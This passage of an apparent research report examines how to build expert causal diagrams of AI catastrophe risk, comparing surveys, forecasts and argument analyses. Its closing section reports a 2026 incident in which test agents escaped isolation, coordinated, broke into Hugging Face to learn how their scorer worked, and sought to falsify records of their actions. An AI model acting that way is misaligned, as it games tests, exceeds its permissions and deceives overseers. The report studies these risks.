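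Such a study can help a researcher decide which pathways to include. When the experts were asked for their top three concerns, the most common answer was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 27 percent named it, and 24 percent named power centralisation. A model that covered only misalignment would leave out much of what this panel worries about.

The study can't supply the arrows for a causal diagram because, as Saeri and colleagues note, experts who gave the same rating may have had different causal pathways in mind. One category, "dangerous capabilities", covers harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so two people could agree on its probability while expecting entirely different events. David Manheim of MTAIR, Ze Shen Chin and Krystal Jackson are also among the study's authors, many of whom served as panellists, so some of the people behind the diagrams also worked on the study that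 might be used to check them.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public, and scores their predictions over time. In late spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's summary of a Bloomberg article, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10 percent of the world's population. Such a precisely defined outcome would make a good final node. Scoring the same people year after year could also show whose judgement to trust on measurable nodes. But like the other surveys, this one measures how likely people think an event is, without showing how they think it would come about.

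### The International AI Safety Report as a model

An institution can also take responsibility for saying what experts believe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) grew out of world leaders' request for a shared evidence base at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. A separate team of more than 30 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text and had full discretion over it. Senior advisers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed drafts.

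Separating nomination from authorship gives governments influence over the report but no veto. Developers of a reference model could adopt this arrangement and, like the report, name contributors and their institutions. They could also explain the model's scope as the report does. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which left out bias, privacy and environmental harm. Because scope determines which experts have something to contribute, developers should decide it publicly before recruiting them.

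The report's way of recording disagreement is less suitable for a reference model. Bengio takes ultimate responsibility for the text, and a disclaimer says that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government. Where the future is uncertain, the report can describe several possibilities. For example, its executive summary says that AI progress up to 2030 might slow, continue or accelerate, but doesn't identify which experts expect each outcome. That is enough for a minister who needs to prepare for all three. But someone coding interviews needs to know whether the experts on a given arrow accept it, and a general disclaimer doesn't show this.

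### A procedure for choosing

A research team could combine these lessons in four steps. The costs below are judgements, since they depend on the size of the model.

1. **Assign nodes to panels.** The team gives each node to the panel that knows most about it, and each arrow between two panels' nodes to both. Machine-learning researchers would judge how long adequate testing takes, for example, and would discuss with social scientists whether competition cuts it short. These joint arrows take the most time, because the panels first have to agree on what the nodes mean. If the team has assigned them badly, experts will be unable to say what happens between two connected nodes, or a vague node such as "governing systems" will end up with nobody responsible for it.

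2. **Publish the selection rules.** Before recruiting, the team states what qualifies someone for each panel. Afterwards it reports how many people it invited, how many accepted, how many were personal contacts and who paid. Saeri and colleagues, for instance, disclose that an Australian bank funded their study and reviewed its design. Publishing costs little money, but it rules out filling a panel with convenient acquaintances. Experts who want anonymity can appear in the totals. The team can test the rules by redrawing the diagram without one panel, or without everyone recruited through contacts. If a supposedly agreed arrow disappears when a handful of friends leave, the selection produced it.

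3. **Mark disputed nodes and arrows.** For each one, the team records how many of the relevant experts accept it and why the others don't. It should set the threshold in advance, such as a quarter of a panel dissenting. In Field's survey, 35 percent agreed that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, so by that rule "You can always pull the plug" would fall under a disputed arrow and a coder couldn't mark it wrong. The price is a weaker standard, with fewer lay beliefs that count as mistakes. A diagram with no disputed arrows should arouse suspicion, given how much experts disagree in surveys. One with nothing but disputed arrows is a map of a debate, and can't serve as a standard at all.

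4. **Let excluded groups review the draft.** The scope and the selection rules will always leave some people out, such as ethics scholars who reject the focus on catastrophe, or laboratory staff who rarely publish. The team pays some of them to look for missing nodes and biased wording, and publishes its reply to every objection. This adds weeks or months, and reviewers will ask for more nodes than an interviewer can use. If the replies are all polite refusals, the review was a formality. A more embarrassing sign comes later, when lay interviewees keep describing a route to catastrophe that one of the excluded groups could have pointed out before the interviews began.

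## Checking whether experts who disagree on probabilities share a causal structure

Even a well-chosen panel of experts will disagree about how likely catastrophe is. A single reference model could still represent them all if they accepted the same nodes and arrows and differed only on the probabilities. For example, two experts can agree that testing prevents unsafe releases but disagree about how often it does. A coder who ignores probabilities would then code an interviewee's remark about testing the same way under either expert's model.

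Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis directly for AI catastrophe. But several projects have tried to find out why experts disagree, and they have produced relevant results.

### Three ways to disagree

A diagram with probabilities at its nodes is a recipe for a calculation. The chance of any complete set of outcomes x₁ to xₙ is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | Pa(x₁)) × … × P(xₙ | Pa(xₙ)),

where Pa(xᵢ) again means the parents of xᵢ. If the hypothesis is right, experts agree on the list of variables and on each variable's parents, and only put different values into the terms on the right.

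Experts could instead disagree about which factors to include, so that one expert's diagram lacks a node that another's has. Some sceptics argue that an AI would need strong physical abilities, as well as intelligence, to do severe harm. None of Carlsmith's six premises covers this requirement. An interviewee who says "It can't do much without hands" has named a factor that those sceptics consider crucial and Carlsmith leaves out.

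Two experts could also include the same factors but disagree about the arrows between them. Both may include warning shots and testing, while only one believes that a frightening incident makes developers test more. They may also disagree about an arrow's direction, if one thinks governments race because AI is becoming powerful and the other thinks the race is causing AI to become powerful.

Finally, they could accept the same arrow but disagree about a probability. Both might believe that people can shut down a misbehaving system, but one expects this to work 95 times in 100 and the other 60.

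Disagreements about arrows and disagreements about probabilities are not sharply distinct. Suppose one expert thinks a frightening incident would raise the chance of thorough testing from 30 to 31 percent, and another thinks it would stay at 30. Strictly, only the first believes there is an arrow from the incident to testing, but for interview coding they agree.

### Superforecasters and the six premises

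In the best-known comparison of probabilities, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report. They first wrote reviews and gave probabilities on their own, then challenged one another on a shared platform and made their last updates in May 2023. The table compares their medians with Carlsmith's figures from 2021.

| Premise, in brief | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters' product so far |
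|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power, with great harm | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

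The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on each of the first three premises. After those three, their running product is twice his. They were far less worried on the last three, and premise 5 makes the biggest difference, because their figure for it is an eighth of Carlsmith's. (Asked directly, they put the overall risk at 1 percent, which is higher than the product of their medians.)

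Without premise 6, which is mainly a value judgement, the two products differ by a factor of about ten.

These figures fit the hypothesis of a shared structure quite well. On that reading, the superforecasters accept that companies will build dangerous systems and struggle to make them safe, but are more confident that people can stop the damage from spreading. Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each consideration, rather than which considerations matter.

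But the same 5 percent could come from quite different causal diagrams. One forecaster might accept Carlsmith's account of how harm spreads but expect correction to work. Another might see no way for a trillion dollars of damage to lead to permanent disempowerment, and so reject the arrow between them. A third might think AI couldn't take over without an army of robots, and so add a node for one. Because the survey collected only a probability, it would not have captured these differences.

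Two details of the exercise show how this can go wrong. One forecaster gave two sets of answers, based on two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them for the published spreadsheet. Averaging is reasonable when the aim is a median, but for a reference model it discards the useful finding that the node had two meanings. Another forecaster entered 0.01 percent for several questions where the written review supported a different answer or none.

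### Objections to the shape of the argument

The clearest case of someone assigning probabilities to the premises without accepting the structure is another reviewer of Carlsmith's report. The reviewer gave the six premises probabilities of 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95 percent, which multiply to 30 percent, but also made what they called a serious complaint about how the report divides up the risk.

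Carlsmith's premises describe how a catastrophe could happen. The reviewer wanted to start instead from how people could reach a situation where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. For example, the major developers might agree to slow down, or use safer AI systems to police dangerous ones. The reviewer thought Carlsmith's framing leads people to ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system.

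If, for example, each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of releasing a system that takes over, the total risk is 5 percent with one developer and 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, with twenty. Someone who pictures a single developer while answering premise 5 will therefore give far too low a probability for a world with twenty.

In a diagram, the reviewer's objection would become two nodes, one for the number of groups able to build dangerous systems and one for whether any lasting protection against them is in place. Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody deploys such systems. He resisted the wider focus on good outcomes because it would bring in people who misuse well-behaved AI, merely mediocre futures, and risks unrelated to AI, all outside the scope of his report. Misuse is a poor reason to reject the reviewer's approach here, since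 a reference model has to cover it anyway.

Nate Soares, another critic of the report, had complained that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as something that requires many conditions to hold together, when it might be more natural to think of many separate ways to fail. In a fault tree, this is a disagreement about the gate. By a standard rule of logic,

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C).

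Two experts could give the same probabilities for individual conditions and still disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. Suppose each considers five independent conditions and gives each a 50 percent chance. An expert who thinks catastrophe requires all five would put its probability at about 3 percent, while one who thinks survival requires all five would put it at about 97 percent, because any one failure would be enough for catastrophe.

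### Eight weeks of argument

The same dispute about gates came up when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the institute's earlier tournament. The other eleven were concerned about AI risk, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10 percent.

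The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs for calls, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The table gives the median forecasts of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100.

| Group | At the start | At the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
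| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The two ranges still didn't overlap after two months, and some forecasts changed for reasons that had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover". The study counted only extinction or a near-total and lasting collapse, not a takeover that left people alive, so this participant's forecast dropped without any sign of greater confidence that people would stay in control.

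This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported some change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some of that last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. A causal diagram would show this as a condition added to an arrow.

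#### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study were short-term questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that they expected to change their forecasts the most. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 33. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a person whose forecast is 25 percent. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would lower her forecast to 6.2 percent and a no would raise it to 29.7 percent. The average has to match her present forecast:

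0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them.

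The weak cruxes don't show that the two sides had different causal diagrams. A sceptic at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect to change her forecast much, because a more than 10 percent chance of later moving to 1 percent or above would already put it above 0.1 percent. Cruxes also measure inferential links rather than causal ones, since a finding by METR would be evidence of danger but wouldn't cause it.

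The groups' top cruxes mostly differed. The concerned participants' cruxes tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. The two groups could share one causal diagram that contains all of these nodes and be unsure about different parts of it, or they could have separate diagrams.

Participants may even have interpreted the same question as describing different events. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who already fears AI might read "an AI resists being shut down" as a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless incident that only technically qualifies. If so, the node would have the same name in both people's causal models but refer to different events.

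#### What they agreed on

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent in the concerned group. They also gave similar probabilities for at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

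The study's best evidence for a shared structure is that the sceptics thought serious harm from AI fairly likely given enough time, so much of their disagreement with the other side was about speed. But the thousand-year question combined deliberate extinction, accidents, misuse, a halving of the population and a collapse in well-being, so two people could give similar answers while expecting quite different pathways.

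The survey at the end gives some contrary evidence. Asked for each side's best arguments, one concerned participant wrote "Extinction looks conjunctive" for the sceptics and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" for her own side. By "conjunctive" she meant that many things would have to happen together. The sceptics also made the first argument, but they did not attribute the second to their opponents. They could list only three arguments, so they may have understood it and preferred others. A researcher would still most need to check this second argument, because it concerns the causal structure rather than the probabilities.

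The Forecasting Research Institute also traces part of the disagreement to broader worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. A researcher would prune this kind of evidence from MTAIR, so people could disagree about it and still accept the same causal diagram.

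We don't know whether the experts would accept the diagram, because nobody asked them to draw one. The institute acknowledges that it didn't ask how the crux questions were related to one another, and the diagram's arrows would have to show those relations.

### Extracting the disagreement from what people say

Another approach is to look for causal claims in what people have already said. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many prominent people in AI. They used language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and five types of premise: facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work and produced the final version.

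The models then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, kept the pairs with incompatible conclusions, and identified the premises that clashed. They classified a clash as a root if it would remain after any other clash was settled. The table shows the average share of roots involving each type of premise, next to the share expected if people disagreed about each type as often as they used it.

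| Type of premise | Share of roots | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

If experts shared a causal structure and differed only on probabilities, we would expect their disagreements to be mainly about forecasts. Instead, the largest group is about causal claims. This is evidence against a shared structure, but it is weaker than it appears, because experts can disagree about a causal claim while agreeing that the causal link exists.

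Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, disagree in several ways. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, leaving time to add safeguards, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and escape permanent control. Both could accept an arrow from the speed of progress to the chance of correction and still disagree about the speed. LeCun also believes that good AI systems could be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster allows no second chance, which amounts to denying the arrow from good AIs to recovery in such a disaster.

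LeCun and Yampolskiy both think AI's capability affects how controllable it is, but they disagree about the effect. LeCun argues that better AI is more controllable, just as better jet engines are safer. Yampolskiy argues that improvement includes self-modification, which makes control harder. A diagram with only an arrow from capability to control would make them appear to agree, so a reference model needs to record whether each cause raises or lowers the node its arrow points to.

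Missing nodes are harder to find this way because Koçak and colleagues count a clash only when two people make incompatible claims about the same thing. If one guest discusses robots at length and the other never mentions them, this method doesn't count the difference.

Two doctoral students checked the extraction by working through 30 summaries of guests' views themselves, then comparing their results with the models'. In an early version, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. After improvements, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing made up. This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from summaries, but it doesn't show that they classified the clashes correctly. The figures in the table come from that classification.

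The models also had to infer what guests left unsaid, including about a third of the causal claims. An interviewer can ask an expert whether she believes in an unstated link, but software working from a recording has to fill the gap by assuming that she was coherent.

Podcast guests aren't a representative panel, and the method deliberately pairs people with opposing conclusions, so their arguments may exaggerate how much experts in general disagree about causes. These arguments are most useful as a list of causal links to ask experts about.

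### A test of agreement on arrows

The direct way to test the hypothesis is to have experts draw their causal diagrams independently, and then to compare the arrows. The experts should come from rival camps, such as Field's two clusters of belief, and shouldn't see Carlsmith's argument or MTAIR before drawing.

Each expert first lists the factors they think matter. The researchers keep these lists, because only they show which factors each expert left out, and then merge them into one set with precise definitions. Next, the experts consider pairs of factors from this set and say whether changing the first, with the other factors held fixed, would noticeably change the second, and in which direction. The researchers need to define "noticeably" with a threshold, such as a change of five percentage points, or a doubling or halving if the outcome is rare. The experts give probabilities only after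 they have answered these questions.

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of nodes. Ten nodes have 90 possible arrows (10 × 9) and twenty have 380, so for a large diagram the researchers would have to ask only about the arrows that experts or interviewees are most likely to mention.

Here is a small example with two invented experts, Ana and Ben, and five possible arrows.

| Possible arrow | Ana | Ben |
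|---|---|---|
| Competition → testing | Lowers | Lowers |
| Testing → unsafe release | Lowers | Lowers |
| Unsafe release → loss of control | Raises | Raises |
| Warning shots → testing | No arrow | Raises |
| Warning shots → competition | No arrow | No arrow |

The two experts agree on four of the five possible arrows, or 80 percent. That figure counts the arrow both left out as an agreement. In a large diagram, experts will leave out most of the possible arrows, so almost any two people would seem to agree. A stricter measure divides the number of arrows both drew in the same direction by the number at least one of them drew, which here gives three out of four, or 75 percent.

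Another measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. Ana drew 60 percent of the arrows and Ben drew 80 percent. If they had drawn them at random at those rates, they would have agreed on whether to draw an arrow 56 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they filled:

κ = (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.55.

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no more than chance.

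Suppose Ana thinks an unsafe release would lead to loss of control 40 percent of the time, and Ben thinks 5 percent. Their forecasts could differ widely even if a coder used the same three arrows in both of their causal diagrams. The statement "They're all rushing, so nobody checks it properly" fits both diagrams, but "They'll only get careful after something awful happens" fits only Ben's.

Experts can disagree about something important even when the score is high. In this example, warning shots can affect other events only through the disputed arrow, so a law requiring companies to report near misses might help according to Ben but would do nothing according to Ana. The researchers should therefore also check whether experts agree about which actions can affect the final outcome.

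Two experts are too few to show whether the camps share a causal structure. With twelve experts from each of two camps, there would be 66 pairs within each camp and 144 pairs across them. Comparing the within-camp pairs with the cross-camp pairs is more informative than any fixed pass mark, because it shows whether belonging to a camp makes a difference. The percentages below use the stricter measure and are only illustrative, so a research team should set its own before collecting data.

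| Average agreement within camps | Average agreement across camps | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | One model, with disputed arrows marked |
| 75% | 35% | One model for each camp |
| 30% | 30% | No reference model yet |

The first result would support the hypothesis, particularly if people with very different forecasts drew similar diagrams. The researchers could then build one model without probabilities.

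If experts agreed within each camp but not between camps, researchers would need several models. According to Jackson and colleagues, participants in their workshop were moving towards the view that AI risk modelling needs several models anyway, and that differences between them can reveal which assumptions matter most. Two models might give very different estimates of damage and still rank the same safety measures in the same order. Climate scientists and epidemiologists can average the forecasts of different models, but someone coding interviews would have to compare each one with both diagrams. An interviewee who thought that testing made unsafe releases more likely would be mistaken under both Ana's and Ben's diagrams. One who expected a disaster to make companies careful would agree with Ben's diagram but not Ana's.

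Low agreement everywhere is harder to interpret. The experts might have no common account of how AI catastrophe would happen, or the nodes might be so vague that people answered different questions. Asking the same experts again a few weeks later would help distinguish these explanations. If their answers changed, the researchers should rewrite the nodes and repeat the test. If each expert's answers were stable but the experts still disagreed with each other, there would be no expert standard for judging lay beliefs.

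## Putting misalignment and misuse into one diagram

Experts could agree about the arrows within each pathway and still lack a model of the whole risk. Carlsmith's argument and Barrett and Baum's tree are mainly about misalignment, and Chin's flowcharts show each risk separately. An interviewee may mention terrorists and disobedient machines in the same sentence, so a coder needs a single diagram with a place for both.

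### Why categories are not enough

The diagram could start from a published classification of AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) uses three categories: malicious use, where people deliberately cause harm with AI; malfunctions, where systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. The earlier *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four: malicious use, the AI race, organisational risks such as accidents and leaks, and rogue AIs that people can't control. The table applies both schemes to the same examples.

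| Example | Bengio and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a model to help make a biological weapon | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| A system deceives its overseers and escapes their control | Malfunctions | Rogue AIs |
| A careless laboratory lets a dangerous model leak | No clear place | Organisational risks |
| Rivals hand work to AI until they can't do without it | Systemic risks | AI race |

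The labels can mislead because sources use them differently. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so a terrorist attack using such a model might count as systemic under the Act and as malicious use in the *International AI Safety Report*.

The categories also overlap, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Manipulation, for example, fits all three. They discuss it mainly under malicious use, because criminals can use AI to trick people out of money. But they add that companion apps can make users dependent without anyone intending it, and that a system might manipulate people to escape human oversight.

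A category labels a whole event, but a pathway may pass through several categories. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a company in an AI race saves money on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone with malicious intent gets hold of it. The story starts in their AI race category, continues through organisational risks and ends in malicious use. If coders had to choose one category, interviewees who talked about the race and those who talked about the malicious user would seem to fear different things, though both might have this story in mind.

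A single system can also involve both misuse and misalignment. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that someone might deliberately give an AI ambitious goals and little supervision, ideal conditions for it to seek power. As long as the system does what this person wants, the harm is misuse. If it then acts against that person too, the scenario continues along a misalignment pathway.

Their scheme is more useful when a researcher separates its categories by causal role. The AI race and organisational weakness do harm mostly by making other things more likely, so they belong near the top of a diagram. Malicious use and rogue AIs belong in the middle, as routes by which the harm happens.

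### MTAIR's narrow opening for misuse

MTAIR already has misalignment and misuse in one diagram, but it includes misuse only under strict conditions. On its decisive-advantage branch, the leading project can count as "misaligned" if the people directing an obedient system have destructive aims. A coder would have to remember this use of the word, since most AI researchers apply it to machines.

These people must also lead the development of high-level machine intelligence and win a decisive strategic advantage. These conditions fit a dictator who uses AI to seize power over the world, but not a terrorist with a biological weapon. The terrorist may use somebody else's model, which falls far short of high-level machine intelligence, and could kill millions of people without being able to overcome all opposition.

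MTAIR's other failure mode, Loss of Control, doesn't include the terrorist either. It covers advanced AI systems that gradually or suddenly take influence away from people, and competition so extreme that it destroys most of what people value. A researcher could include him by weakening the definition of a decisive advantage, but that node would then no longer distinguish a takeover from an attack, so it is better to give him a separate branch.

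### The misuse branch

In this branch, access to an AI model adds to what a malicious person can do, unless safeguards prevent the model from helping. Intent and capability together lead to the release of a biological agent. How governments and health services respond then determines how many people die. For a cyberattack, launching the attack would replace the release, and the rest of the branch would stay much the same.

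**Access** depends largely on how developers distribute their models. Bengio and colleagues explain that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall them. Users can then run the model where nobody monitors them and remove its safeguards more easily. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23 percent of the best-performing AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source.

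**Intent** needs its own node because most people who could do great harm don't want to. The Aum Shinrikyo cult was one exception. It killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and access to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to this number, so AI would raise the risk if it gave more people this ability.

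Suppose that one capable person in a million would start a pandemic (an invented figure). With 30,000 capable people, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^30,000 ≈ 3%.

With 3 million capable people, the chance is about 95 percent. That is about 32 times as high for a hundred times as many people, so the risk grows in proportion to their number only while it is small. The calculation also assumes that the newcomers are as likely to want a pandemic as the trained scientists were. They might be more likely to want one, since years of training may put off impulsive or disturbed people, or they might be less likely to succeed. With separate nodes for intent and capability, experts can disagree about these points without redrawing the branch.

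**Capability** includes knowledge, skills, equipment and materials, and the evidence about AI is strongest for knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that one model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Early studies of whether AI helps novices with harmless stand-ins for weapons work found little or no effect, but a more recent one found a substantial effect. Some experts still think that obtaining materials and carrying out complex procedures would stop most novices. Experts also disagree about whether AI helps beginners or people with expertise more, so a coder shouldn't mark either belief as a mistake.

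The diagram should have two nodes for safeguards, one for limits on the model's help and another for checks on materials. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or leave data about pathogens out of its training. Companies that make DNA for customers can screen orders, which may stop an attacker whose model has no safeguards.

The **Release** node should read "release of a biological agent". An interviewee who says "They should never have released it" probably means the release of the model, which concerns access.

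**Response** comes after the attack and affects how severe it is. It includes disease surveillance, vaccines, antiviral drugs and measures to reduce infection indoors. The response would have to be fast. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the US population within 100 days of its detection.

### Building the joint diagram

The researcher starts with the outcome, because the misalignment and misuse pathways can join only if they end at the same event. A usable outcome is that at least a tenth of the world's population dies or people permanently lose control of their future. "Existential catastrophe" is unsuitable because it depends on value judgements. The one-tenth threshold excludes an attack that kills a million people, so the researcher should specify in the coding notes how to record such stories.

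The three middle parts of the diagram come next. The misalignment part can use the nodes from Carlsmith's prose, including objectives, deception, deployment and power-seeking. The misuse part is the branch above. The structural part is a single box for now, in which people hand decisions to AI until they can't take them back.

The researcher then looks for causes that appear in more than one middle, and merges them into shared nodes at the top.

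```
                      regulation
                          |
                          v
         competition, capability, security
             |            |            |
             v            v            v
       misalignment     misuse     structural
         middle         middle       middle
             |            |            |
             +------------+------------+
                          |
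                          v
       mass death or permanent loss of control
```

The drawing bundles many arrows together. The table separates them and shows where one is missing.

| Shared node | Effect on misalignment | Effect on misuse | Effect on structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Less testing before deployment | Less money for security, so models leak | Companies and states hand over decisions to keep up |
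| Capability | Systems get better at deceiving people | Attackers get more help | Handing over decisions brings larger gains |
| Security | A system has more trouble getting out | Thieves have more trouble getting a model | No arrow |
| Regulation | Developers must test more | Fewer people have access to dangerous tools | Some decisions stay with people |

Before merging two nodes, the researcher should check that they are the same. Security is a doubtful case, because stopping thieves from getting in is a different problem from containing an AI. Strong walls around the building, for example, don't contain a system that already has internet access. If experts name different measures for the two problems, security should become a heading with two nodes under it.

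Finally, the researcher adds arrows between the middle parts of the misuse and misalignment pathways. One runs from malicious intent to power-seeking, to cover cases where someone deliberately releases a dangerous AI. Another runs from response to the middle of the misalignment pathway, because a misaligned AI might also use a biological weapon, and vaccines would help regardless of who released it.

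Suppose an interviewee says, "If it just did what we told it, we'd be fine." Obedience would block the misalignment pathway, but a terrorist could still misuse an obedient model. With both pathways in one diagram, the coder can record that the interviewee understands misalignment but has overlooked misuse, which a diagram of misalignment alone would not allow.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

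Some invented figures show what the shared nodes add. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent through misalignment, 3 percent through misuse and 4 percent through structural risks. If the pathways are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.03) × (1 − 0.04) = 0.115, or 11.5 percent.

Now suppose that all three pathways depend on whether there is an AI race, which has a 50% chance of happening. The pathways are independent once we know whether the race happens.

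| | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8% | 5% | 7% | 18.7% |
| No race | 2% | 1% | 1% | 4.0% |
| Average | 5% | 3% | 4% | 11.3% |

Each pathway's average risk is the same as before, and the total risk has hardly changed. The three risks add up to 12 percent, but the total risk is lower, only because more than one pathway could lead to catastrophe in the same future. A race makes that overlap slightly more common.

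But the two models support very different priorities. The independent version contains nothing that would lower all three risks at once. In the version with a race, preventing the race cuts the total risk from 11.3 to 4.0 percent. Eliminating the misalignment pathway, which would be an extraordinary technical achievement, cuts it only to 6.8 percent. The difference is larger for someone who thinks the race has already begun, because the risk then starts at 18.7 percent.

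The shared node therefore matters more than the total. Two experts could agree on a total of 11 percent but disagree about whether a treaty would help. A researcher who compared only their totals would miss that disagreement, which matters to any citizen deciding what to support.

The result assumes that the arrows from the race are causal. If distrust between governments causes both the race and careless safety work, a treaty that stopped the race but left the distrust would do less good than one would expect from the table. The researcher would then need to add distrust as a node and ask experts which arrows should remain.

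When scoring interviews, the researcher should score shared causes separately from pathways. One person might describe rogue machines, terrorists and growing dependence in detail but see no connection between them. Another might say only, "They're all in such a rush that something's bound to go wrong." The second person has covered less of the diagram but has named a cause of all three dangers. The interviewer should ask that person what might go wrong.

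### Testing the diagram on the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the diagram because the public record is unusually detailed, though the incident was far from a catastrophe. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. METR gives a partly independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

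OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in isolated test environments, without some of the usual safeguards, so that the results would show their full ability. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and some reached the internet. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which broke into part of its systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

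The agents were trying to pass the test. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The agents had assumed the scorer would check how they reached each answer. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

#### An event that changed category

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model it was. At that point a criminal using AI was a natural suspect, which would have made the attack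 a case of malicious use.

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said publicly that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, The Record reports. The attack now looked like a malfunction. The agents' actions were the same, but the answer about intent had moved the event to another category, whereas in the joint diagram it changes only the intent node.

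#### Which nodes it touches

| Node | What happened | Where the node belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents got past controls at OpenAI and Hugging Face | Shared |
| Security | The isolation of the test environment failed | Shared |
| Safeguards | OpenAI had turned some of them off for the test | Misuse |
| Objectives | Agents pursued a passing score by means nobody intended | Misalignment |
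| Deception | Agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions | Misalignment |
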